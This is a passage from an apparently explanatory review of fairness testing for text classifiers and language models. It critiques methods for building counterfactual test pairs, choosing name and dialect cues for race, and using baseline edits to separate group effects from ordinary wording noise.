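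Rules and grammars produce more variety. BiasFinder, a tool for testing sentiment analysis, finds descriptions of people in real texts and turns those texts into templates. Using real text makes the tests more realistic, but any mistake in finding a person or tracking a pronoun ends up in the test pairs. ASTRAEA generates sentences from a formal grammar, a set of rules for which phrases can go where.

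Srinivasan and Abdel compared three methods: templates, their own version of ASTRAEA's approach, and GenFair, which applies rules to vary sentences from templates. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when the words are hard for a language model to predict. A pair "failed" if the tone of GPT-4's replies broke the rule the researchers had set.

| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Coherence (higher is better) | Pairs GPT-4 failed |
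| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates | 116 | 0.81 | 54% |
| ASTRAEA-style grammar | 6,722 | 0.34 | 39% |
| GenFair | 291 | 0.70 | 73% |

The grammar's bad scores are probably weak evidence about the original ASTRAEA. Srinivasan and Abdel's version has a pattern that can produce sentences like "The Islam Asian Arabic, who is an teacher from an low-income, feels happy."

GenFair found the most failures, but its 73% failure rate is not a rate of discrimination, because its pairs often change more than a protected attribute. In the paper's main example, a female "beginner" engineer in "severe financial hardship" becomes a male "senior" engineer in "financial hardship". A good adviser would write to these two people in different tones. Another rule turns a nurse who wins recognition for excellent care into one who doesn't, and GenFair still counts a difference in tone as a failure.

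Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models*, rank types of edit by how much the two texts differ. They prefer larger differences, on the theory that these expose more faults, and report finding 22% more faults than with a random order. Their example changes "The teacher explained the concept clearly" to "The engineer explained the idea effectively." Texts that differ more will get different answers more often, but the tester then has less reason to blame the protected attribute.

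Testers can also apply word lists directly to real documents. In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) took 116 words for race, 230 for gender and 98 for body from a collection of annotated social media posts. Their tool, also called HINTER, swaps these words in film reviews and legal texts, then compares the new text's grammar with the original's. It checks each word's part of speech and the links between words, but allows small additions such as "disabled man" for "man". Of 132 million new texts, 97.58% failed this check.

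That figure overstates how many texts were unusable. Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, gave a sample of the rejected texts an average score of 73.4%, compared with 78.4% for their originals, so many of them must have been readable. Souani and colleagues also count every changed output on a rejected text as a false alarm. They found 7.6 million, about ten times as many changed outputs as on accepted texts. But HINTER rejected about 40 texts for each one it accepted, so the rejected texts don't seem to have changed the output unusually often.

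The check also accepts some bad pairs. HINTER's published algorithm replaces one word with its partner and leaves the pronouns unchanged, so "The man lost his keys" would become "The woman lost his keys". This pair would pass the check because the two sentences have the same grammatical structure, even though "his" now seems to refer to somebody else.

Qian and colleagues instead trained a language model with 406 million parameters to do the rewriting. Its training dataset, PANDA, contains 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages that 524 crowdworkers produced over five months. The model takes a passage, a word in it and a target such as "man", and outputs the full rewritten passage.

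One test sentence describes a woman who bends over to "kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". AugLy, a rule-based tool, turned this into "kiss him friends cheek before sliding in next to him", and another tool, TextFlint, changed nothing. The trained network correctly wrote "his friends cheek" and kept the last "her", which refers to the friend. On a larger test set, its output differed from a human rewrite by an average of 5.2 word edits, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint. Some of these differences aren't mistakes, because a name can have more than one valid replacement. Queen Victoria could become King Jacob, for example.

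The network also makes unintended changes. It rewrote "A 'black Austin Powers?'" as "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'", with the wrong article. In a passage about an eleven-year-old, it correctly changed the age to twenty and "boys" to "men", but it also capitalized "i" and "march". Such edits can change the correct answer. In one of Qian and colleagues' tests, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. RoBERTa, a widely used language model, changed its answer on 6.9% of the pairs. The rewriting network's grammatical errors, rather than the protected attribute, may have caused some of those changes.

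A tester can now skip the training and ask a general language model to make Anna a man, keep Clara as she is and change nothing else. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies and describes constructing valid changes as a long-standing obstacle that language models can reduce. A current model should easily handle the ambiguous "her" and long documents, and it doesn't need a complete term list. But the tester has less control over the rest of the text. The model may correct a spelling mistake, soften a complaint or give Adam a job that is more common among men, and its edits may differ each time. Comparing the two texts word by word catches most such edits, and a program can reject any pair that differs outside an agreed set of words.

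Testers can also leave the text unchanged and put a description of a person in front of it. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, 2025) used 21 such descriptions to test three small language models that classified the sentiment of comments. Up to a third of the consistency checks failed. This method avoids grammar repair, but it gives the model information that the original text didn't contain. The models in this study also retrieved related passages before answering, and the added words could change which passages they retrieved.

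Whichever method the tester chooses, even a few invalid pairs can distort the result, because flips are often rare. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, average flip rates were between 3% and 5%. If 40 of 1,000 pairs flip and 30 pairs are invalid, the number of valid flips could range from 10 to 40. It seems sensible to read a random sample of all the pairs and a separate sample of those that flip, and publish the share of invalid pairs in each.

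### Changing two attributes together

Souani and colleagues built HINTER mainly to change two attributes at once. They use the term "hidden bias" when a model's answer changes only if both attributes change, as also happens with some rows in a table.

They tested 18 models, and 14.61% of the texts with two changes produced a different output from the original text. Of these differences, 16.62% were hidden, which is about 2.4% of all the texts with two changes.

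| Task | Available labels | Texts with a changed output | Share of changes that were hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 5.4% | 28% |
| Topic of contract clauses | 100 | 4.6% | 12% |
| Topic of US Supreme Court opinions | 14 | 10.6% | 19% |
| Violations in European human rights cases | 11 | 11.4% | 18% |
| Topics of EU laws | 100 | 21.7% | 15% |

The differences between tasks may come more from the form of the answer than from bias. A model can give an EU law several labels at once, and a change in any of them counts as a changed output. On this task, GPT-3.5 changed its output for 91% of the texts. It also performed poorly, with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, of only 31%. A model that is close to guessing may change its labels after almost any edit. A baseline edit that leaves the protected attributes alone would show how much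 of the 91% is related to race or sex.

Souani and colleagues also say that testing single attributes misses five times as many cases as testing two together. They count 57,160 changed outputs that only the double test found, and 11,705 that only the single test found. But the double test found almost five times as many changed outputs overall, because there are so many ways to combine two words. Each test missed about 17% of the changed outputs that the other found. This is a good reason to run both tests, but it doesn't show that the double test is five times better.

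The published examples of hidden bias also raise doubts about the pairs. In one film review, "people" becomes "trans women" and "British" becomes "Pakistani", producing the claim that "Pakistani moviegoers will recognise the fat one from Cannon and Ball". Cannon and Ball were a British comedy duo, so the original sentence depends on the audience being British. GPT-3.5 changed its label from negative to positive after both swaps.

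Another review calls a cartoon "so funny and cute", and HINTER replaces "cute" with "manly", treating both as words about bodies. The grammar check accepts the change because both words are adjectives, but "cute" here praises the cartoon rather than describing anyone's body. When "people" was also changed to "non-masculine people", GPT-3.5 changed its label to negative. The tester can't tell how much of the label change is due to gender and how much to losing a word of praise.

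### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues studied classifiers that detect toxic comments, which are rude or disrespectful and likely to make people leave a discussion. Their starting model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Such models learn from comments in which "gay" often occurs as an insult.

They call their requirement *counterfactual token fairness*. Let f(x) be the model's toxicity score for a comment x, and let Φ(x) be the set of comments made by swapping one identity term in x for another. The model meets the requirement if f(x) and f(x′) differ by no more than a tolerance ε for every x′ in Φ(x). To measure how far a model falls short, they use the average difference:

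gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x).

A dataset's gap is the average gap over all its comments that contain an identity term. The starting model's scores for five versions of one sentence show how this works.

| Sentence | Score | Gap over these five versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.35 |
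| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The gap for "gay" is 0.78, the average of its differences from the other four scores (0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96). A large gap, like a flip, doesn't show which answer is wrong. For example, the sentence about straight people has a gap of 0.42, although its score of 0.02 seems about right. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the sentence about gay people counts as toxic, so the decision flips in four of the ten pairs. The gap also reflects the difference between "Christian" and "Muslim", which doesn't flip the decision.

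Garg and colleagues tried three repairs. *Blindness* replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the model can't tell the groups apart. *Augmentation* adds the swapped comments to the training data with the original labels. *Logit pairing* adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to the training objective whenever the raw scores for a comment and its swapped version differ. The table shows the gaps they measured on comments of up to ten tokens.

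| Model | Non-toxic comments, terms used in training | Non-toxic comments, other terms | Toxic comments, terms used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

The second column of gaps shows how much the results depend on the term list. Logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the 35 terms used in training, but reduced it by only a sixth for the others. Testing a repaired model with the same list its developers used will make the model look much fairer than it is.

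The blind model gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61, so it would label both toxic at a cut-off of 0.5. Logit pairing did better here, scoring both at 0.14.

The measure covers only swaps of single terms. Turning "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews requires changing "church" as well. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) points out that earlier methods mostly handled short texts or texts with one sensitive word, and presents a method for generating versions of a text in which several sensitive words change.

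### Pairs whose answers should differ

Some swaps change the right answer. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a toxicity model should give them different scores. Garg and colleagues, who use this example, call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

Their partial solution is to look at toxic and non-toxic comments separately and rely mainly on the non-toxic ones. If a comment is harmless, most versions of it about other groups should be harmless too. But if a comment is toxic because it attacks a vulnerable group, replacing that group may remove the insult. They point out that relying on non-toxic comments doesn't always work, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

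Training a model with logit pairing to ignore the difference made its scores more equal, partly because the model missed insults that target particular groups. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original model classified correctly and the model with logit pairing got wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterparts. Logit pairing corrected only 20 of the original model's mistakes, none of them on asymmetric comments.

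In medicine, sex and age often matter to the answer, as with the model of hospital deaths in the first section. An enlarged prostate is a likely cause of a weak urine stream in a 65-year-old man, but a model would be wrong to suggest it for most women. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, so a question about prescribing it to a 25-year-old woman should produce a warning about pregnancy, while the same question about a man need not. Testers can still use such cases if they compare only a part of the answer that sex shouldn't affect, such as whether the model takes the patient's description of pain seriously.

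Legal texts have similar problems. In an asylum case, a gay man may fear prison because his country criminalizes homosexuality. Changing "gay" to "straight" removes the reason for his claim, so the decision should change. HINTER's experiments on human rights cases include this kind of text. One label in these experiments is Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. If an applicant says the police ignored his complaint because he is Roma, changing his ethnicity can delete the facts behind an Article 14 claim. The model would then be right to drop the label, but HINTER counts any changed output as bias.

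The same thing can happen with requests to a chatbot. In *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025) compare a request to write a job description for a software engineer with one for "a software engineer of Hispanic descent", and expect replies with the same sentiment and tone. But US law generally forbids job advertisements that state a preference for one national origin. A model should warn the user about this, and the warning will probably change the reply's tone.

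No program can sort these cases reliably, because the right answer depends on the task and on how people use a word. It is probably best for people who know the field to mark each type of pair as "same answer", "different answer" or "unclear" before the test. If they do this after seeing the model's answers, they may be tempted to explain away embarrassing changes in its answers.

### ADF and the synonyms of "Jews"

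Zhang and colleagues extended ADF, their gradient-guided search method for tabular data, to toxicity classifiers. They made lists of protected terms by hand, including one with 160 countries. A program can't add 1 to a word as it can to a number, so the text version replaces an unprotected word with one of ten "synonyms". It picks the word whose gradient differs most between the two texts in a pair, then chooses the synonym that best matches the direction of the gradient.

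The worked example is a comment complaining that a Wikipedia list gives ammunition to racists and that many of its terms "related to Jews and African Americans" are made up. The protected attribute is ethnicity, and the protected word is "African". Replacing it with other ethnicities from the list of protected words didn't change the model's label, so ADF picked an unprotected word to change, "Jews".

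The ten supposed synonyms were "Jewish", "Christians", "Nazis", "Catholics", "Muslims", "Arabs", "Jew", "Germans", "Gypsies" and "Orthodox". ADF chose "Gypsies". In the new text, replacing "African" did change the label, so ADF recorded a discriminatory instance.

The synonyms come from GloVe, a set of word vectors that researchers computed from billions of words of Wikipedia and news. GloVe gives two words similar vectors if they tend to appear near the same words. Synonyms such as "many" and "several" often do, but so do words that share a topic or category, even if they are opposites. For example, "Jews" and "Catholics" both appear in texts about religion. "Jews" and "Nazis" both appear in texts about the Holocaust, and the vectors don't capture that one group murdered the other.

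The term list made the mistake possible. Jews are an ethnic as well as a religious group, but ADF protects only the words on its list for the attribute under test. The search makes such gaps more serious because it looks for a word that strongly influences the model, and group names influence toxicity models very strongly, as the scores for "gay" and "straight" show. ADF is therefore likely to pick group names that are missing from the list.

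The recorded pair still meets the formal definition, because both texts mention Gypsies and differ only in the ethnicity before "Americans". But the example contains another label change that ADF didn't count. Every ethnicity got the same label when the text said "Jews", but at least one got a different label from the others when it said "Gypsies". So for at least one ethnicity, replacing "Jews" with "Gypsies" must have changed the label by itself. The model therefore failed a substitution test on two ethnic groups, but ADF treated the replacement as a harmless variation in wording.

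Zhang and colleagues checked the quality of their texts with several similarity measures. The texts ADF found differed from the originals by an average of 3.13 tokens. This suggests that length and grammar changed little, but a token count doesn't measure how much the meaning changed. Replacing "Jews" with "Gypsies" counts as one token, the same as replacing "many" with "several".

The counts from the search need the same caution as those for tables. When only the word for ethnicity changed, one of the networks classified 117 of 1,000 real comments differently. ADF's first phase found another 166 discriminatory texts by also changing other words, and its second phase brought the total to 261,746, mostly through small variations in wording. The 117 are the most informative because people wrote those comments and the test changed nothing else about them.

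A tester can prevent the search from replacing "Jews" with "Nazis" by freezing the words on every protected list, not only the list for the attribute under test. A thesaurus is also a safer source of synonyms than word vectors. Reading through the replacement words would have caught "Nazis" too, and it is quick because each word has only ten.

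## Choosing how a prompt signals the group

In a table, a tester changes a person's race by changing one value. A prompt has no column for race, so the tester has to choose a cue that signals it. The user might give the name Tyrone, state that he is Black, or write in a Black American dialect. Even if he says nothing about himself, his earlier conversations with the chatbot might contain hints. The choice matters because different cues have led to opposite conclusions in tests of language models.

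### The résumé experiment

The name method comes from labour economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly chose one résumé of each quality to receive a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh.

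Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names, an increase that could be due to chance. A tester who used only weak résumés would therefore have found a smaller gap.

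Random assignment made the résumés comparable on average, but no employer saw the same résumé under two names. The experiment therefore can't show how a particular employer would have treated the same applicant under a different name, whereas a test pair can show this for a model.

### How researchers choose names

Bertrand and Mullainathan looked through Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped those that people didn't associate with the intended race. Maurice and Jerome failed this check, although they were distinctively Black names in the birth records.

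Many later researchers skipped the second step. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 studies that had sent applications or messages under racially distinctive names. Only 17.5% tested how people perceived the names, and 37.5% reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or another published list.

Testers can now use validated lists of names. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) used population data to pick ten common first names and ten common surnames for each of four groups, then combined them into 400 full names. They added 200 names that pair an Asian surname with a typically White first name. More than 4,000 people then rated the names for race, income, education and citizenship. A tester can use these ratings to pick Black and White names that differ in perceived race but have similar ratings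 on the other three traits. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) provide race ratings for 1,000 first names and ratings on 26 other characteristics for 336 of them.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) instead selects names for their effect on models. It starts with more than 136,000 first names from voter registration records in six southern US states. It then uses a text embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to find the names most distinctive of each group. These names are probably more likely to signal the group to a language model, but they may also be unusually stereotyped.

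Even a well-chosen name represents only part of a group. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York state between 1994 and 2012 had a name that was more common among Black mothers than White mothers. A test with such names may reveal little about how a network treats Black people called Anthony or Ashley. The lists above are also American, and names can have different associations elsewhere. *Beware of names* tests what names signal in Italy and Germany as well as the United States.

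### What else a name signals

The most recognizable Black names also tend to signal a lower social class. In the New York records, 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did 92% of those named Jabari. But only 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. Gaddis asked 7,881 people which race they associated with a set of names. They answered "Black" 92% of the time for Black names given by the least educated mothers, and 60% of the time for those given by the most educated. If a tester keeps only the names that people recognize most reliably, the Black names will mostly come from less educated families.

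Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers were reacting to class. If so, names from more educated families should have received more callbacks. They found no such pattern within any of their four groups of names. For example, résumés with the name Aisha got fewer callbacks than those with the name Latoya, although a larger share of Aishas had mothers who had finished high school. But they had only about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's, so chance could have hidden a moderate effect. Employers also react to what they believe about a name, which may not match the birth records.

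Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured those beliefs in surveys of 11,530 people. Respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names. Even when told the person's education, respondents placed people with Black names in a lower social class, although the gap was much smaller if the person had an Ivy League degree. Language models can make the same association. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), one model linked 93% of Black names to lower status, while another linked none.

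Names also signal age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 people about 228 first names, including all 36 from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. Respondents thought people with the experiment's Black names were younger than people with its White names. Leroy was the only name in the whole set that they saw as clearly Black and over 40. An employer can estimate an applicant's age from a résumé, but a model answering a one-line question about chest pain may have only the name to go on. Johfre found only a weak class signal, perhaps because she asked about the parents' education instead of the person's own. Still, respondents thought people whose names seemed more Black were less likely to have parents who went to college.

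Hispanic and Asian names can make a person seem foreign. In the surveys behind the 600 validated names, respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen than someone with a White name. A model's advice on welfare benefits might therefore differ because of the immigration status a name suggests. The tester can reduce this problem by stating in both prompts that the user is a citizen.

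A model may also split some names into more tokens than others. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined 7,469 fairly common names and found that 47.2% of the White names were a single token in at least one model's vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of the Black names. So models break Black names into several pieces more often. Differences remained after adjustment for name frequency and length. Swapping names can therefore change how the model splits the text as well as which race the name signals.

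These extra signals don't always make a test invalid. An employer who rejects Lakisha because her name suggests she is poor has still rejected her because of her name, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that such associations are part of what race is. But the result can't show how much of the effect would remain if the names signalled the same class.

### Comparing four kinds of cue

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. The study used 14.8 million prompts and three models, of which two were small (Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and one was a frontier model at the time (GPT-5.2).

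Tonneau and colleagues asked the models whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. The models had to answer with "yes", "no" or a number. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. They added the cues to 14,440 basic questions as follows.

| Cue | How it enters the prompt | Versions of each question |
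| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | A line in the model's "memory" gives the user's first name | 200 from each of three name lists |
| Explicit statement | A memory line says, for example, that the user is a Black male | 23 |
| Earlier conversation | A real exchange with a Black or White American comes before the question | 200 from each of two datasets |
| Dialect | The question itself is in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | 1 |

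For the dialect version, GPT-5 nano translated "I have had tremors for a week" into "I been having tremors for a week". A native speaker of AAVE checked all 546 translated phrases used to build the questions and corrected two.

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has no obvious White counterpart. Tonneau and colleagues compared the AAVE questions with the originals in standard American English, which don't specifically signal that the user is White. Using a White regional dialect instead would have introduced differences in region and class. AAVE is also an imperfect signal of race, since many Black Americans don't speak it and some people who do aren't Black.

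### What the correlations mean

The researchers measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each question. If a model's answer to a health question was "yes" 60% of the time without a cue and 70% with Black names, the shift was 10 percentage points. They then calculated the correlation between two cues' shifts across all the questions. The correlation is 1 if the shifts, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

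| What they compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| Black users, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |
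| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

A tester who replaces one list of Black names with another can expect nearly the same pattern of answers, even though the lists share few names. But replacing the names with dialect produces a quite different pattern.

The shifts are measured against prompts that have no cue, whereas every prompt with a name also has an extra memory line. If that line changes the answers whatever name it contains, the shifts for Black and White names will be highly correlated, and so will the shifts for different name lists. This could explain the last two rows even if the model doesn't respond much more to the kind of cue than to the group. A neutral memory line, such as one giving the user's favourite colour, would have been a useful baseline edit.

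Random variation may also partly explain the low figure for dialect. The shift for Black names averages the answers for 100 names per list, but each question had only one dialect version, which GPT-5.2 answered once and the other models answered three times. If dialect and names had the same underlying effect, but random variation accounted for half of the variance in the dialect shifts, the correlation between the dialect and name shifts would be only about 0.71.

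A correlation of 0.98 between the results for Black and White users doesn't show that the model treats them equally. Suppose White names shift the recommended salary on four questions by +$1,000, +$3,000, −$2,000 and +$2,000, while Black names shift it by −$1,000, +$1,000, −$4,000 and $0. The correlation is exactly 1, but the recommended salary is $2,000 lower for Black users on every question. Adding the same amount to all of one group's shifts, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation, so the tester has to compare the averages to find a difference in average outcomes.

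### How the cue changes the conclusion

Tonneau and colleagues made that comparison by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. A ratio above 1 means Black users more often got a "yes" or were told to ask for more money. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios the different cues produced.

| Model | Health | Legal | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.999 to 1.018 |
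| Llama 3.1 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 1.015 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. For example, when GPT-5.2 answered legal questions, one cue would suggest that Black users get "yes" more often and another that they get it less often. The gender cues also disagreed in this way in eight of the nine combinations, although the gender tests had no dialect cue.

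Some of these reversals are too small to matter, because a reversal counts if the two ratios differ clearly from each other, even if neither differs clearly from 1. For Llama's legal advice, the highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so one of the cues in that reversal shows practically no gap between Black and White users.

The researchers also estimate that testing race with a single cue would give a different result from the majority of cues 32% of the time. But they count each name list and each set of conversations as a separate cue, so names make up three of the roughly eight cues and dialect only one. This partly explains why results for names rarely differed from the majority, while those for dialect did in six of the nine combinations. The majority result can also be wrong about how the model treats people who write in AAVE.

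The choice of cue also changes the answers for everyone. When the researchers repeated some of the GPT-5.2 prompts, the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600, depending on the cue. With any one cue, the gap between Black and White users was at most 1.8%, or less than $1,700. A tester who used names to signal Black users and earlier conversations to signal White users could easily mistake the effect of the cue for an effect of race.

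### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that some cues signal the group more strongly than others. To test this, they asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "unknown" as an option, and counted how often the models recognized the Black users.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
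| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversations | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

If a model doesn't connect a name with race, swapping the name may have no effect, even if the model would respond differently if the prompt made clear that the user was Black. Finding no gap with names is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. However, these percentages may understate what the models pick up, since information can affect a model's advice without showing up in its stated guess.

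The other explanation is that cues change the language of the prompt. The researchers measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses the length of sentences and words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The questions without a cue averaged 6.1. Dialect lowered the grade by 0.7, and earlier conversations raised it by about 5. Conversations also lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288.

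The grade was a significant predictor of the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the model's guess about race was significant in seven. In those seven, the guess had a larger effect than the race that the researchers had meant to signal. In the salary task, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it guessed "Black" than when it guessed "White", compared with a difference of about $240 for the intended race.

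These are correlations, because the researchers didn't change the grade or the guess separately from everything else. They also leave most of the variation unexplained. For Llama, the grade, the guess and the intended race together explained less than 5% of the variation in its answers to any of the three kinds of question, after allowing for differences between the questions.

OLMo 2's results are the clearest evidence that a user's language can affect a model's answers separately from the race the model predicts. OLMo 2 never predicted that a user writing in AAVE was Black, but it recommended salaries 8% lower for these users than for those writing in standard English. The grammar or the informal tone may have caused the difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models made racist decisions based on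 dialect alone. To separate the effect of dialect from that of informality, a tester could add a baseline edit that makes the standard English version equally casual.

### Which cue to use

The best starting point is the cue the model will see in use. A résumé screener usually sees names. A chatbot sees how its users write and may have access to their earlier conversations. If an employer removes names before a model reads the résumés, swapping names tests a situation that never occurs in use. The remaining text may still reveal the group, though. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study that found signs of demographic identity in résumés without names across nine models.

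Explicit statements of race are less common in ordinary conversations, but they change little else in the prompt and models usually detect them. They are useful for checking whether a model's responses change with race when the signal is clear. But a model may detect that such a prompt is a test, or have learned to be careful when somebody mentions race, so passing doesn't guarantee equal treatment when the signal is less obvious.

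Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each one separately, along with the range across them. When the cue is a name, it also helps to use many names for each group, so that one odd name can't determine the result, and to state the person's age and education in both prompts. When the cue is dialect, a fluent speaker needs to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

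The report should describe the effect of the cue that the tester changed. For OLMo 2, it can accurately say that "writing in AAVE lowered the recommended salary by 8%." Saying that "the model recommends 8% less to Black users" would be inaccurate, because the effect on Black users as a whole depends on how many of them write in AAVE. If 20% did, and the model treated everyone else equally, the average gap would be 1.6%, due entirely to lower recommendations for those who write in AAVE.

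## Separating a group effect from ordinary variation in answers

Even a well-chosen cue can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the group it signals. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but rewording one sentence in each question changed 14.1%, a difference of only about seven questions.

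The small model, with 8 billion parameters, was about as likely to change its answer after a harmless rewording as after the gender swap. A tester who ran only the swap would have found about 137 changed answers and might have blamed gender for all of them. The result still doesn't rule out a gender effect. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, so the true gap could be about 3 points, or 30 questions. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, the swap changed 7.4% of answers and the rewording changed 6.0%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

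### Building a baseline

Replacing "he" with "she" changes both a patient's gender and the wording of the text, and either change may affect a language model's answer. A baseline edit changes the wording but not the gender, so its effect shows how much of the difference in answers comes from the wording.

The two edits need to be about the same size. When Yang and colleagues reworded patient descriptions by different amounts, one model's flip rate on a question about home care rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. A one-word gender swap would look harmless next to a complete rewrite. Their procedure therefore matches the edits text by text:

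1. Measure the share of tokens that the gender swap changes.
2. Ask a language model to reword the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
3. Check the share, and try again (up to 50 times) if it is off by more than half a percentage point.
4. Run the model under test on the original, the swapped text and the reworded text.
5. Compare how far each edit moved the answer.

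One description comes from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the description's 58 tokens. The matching baseline edit also changes one token, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

Each text has both a gender swap and a baseline edit, so the last step is a paired comparison. Some questions are so close that almost any edit changes the answer, and pairing ensures that they count equally in the gender-swap and baseline results.

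A paraphrase is still an imperfect control because it may slightly change the meaning, especially in medicine, where a small shift in emphasis can suggest a different illness. The baseline is then too high, and the test may miss a real group effect. Two edits that change the same number of tokens can also differ in how much those tokens matter. As a second baseline, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment," before the unchanged text.

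### Measuring changes that don't flip the answer

A flip rate doesn't count changes that don't cross the cut-off, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. Comparing the probabilities directly detects these changes.

One of these is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and let M be their average. The divergence is

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P log₂(P ÷ M),

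and the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the example, M is 90% "yes" and 10% "no", and the divergence is about 0.02.

The tester calculates this number for the gender swap and for the baseline edit, subtracts the second from the first, and tests whether the average difference across all texts is above zero. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, divergences reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed. But the tester needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The tester can estimate them by running each prompt many times, but this costs more.

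### Two results with a baseline

MedPerturb is a dataset of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators reported that changes in gender and writing style affected language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and used matched paraphrases as a baseline. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or made the language more colourful. The models then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed tests or a specialist.

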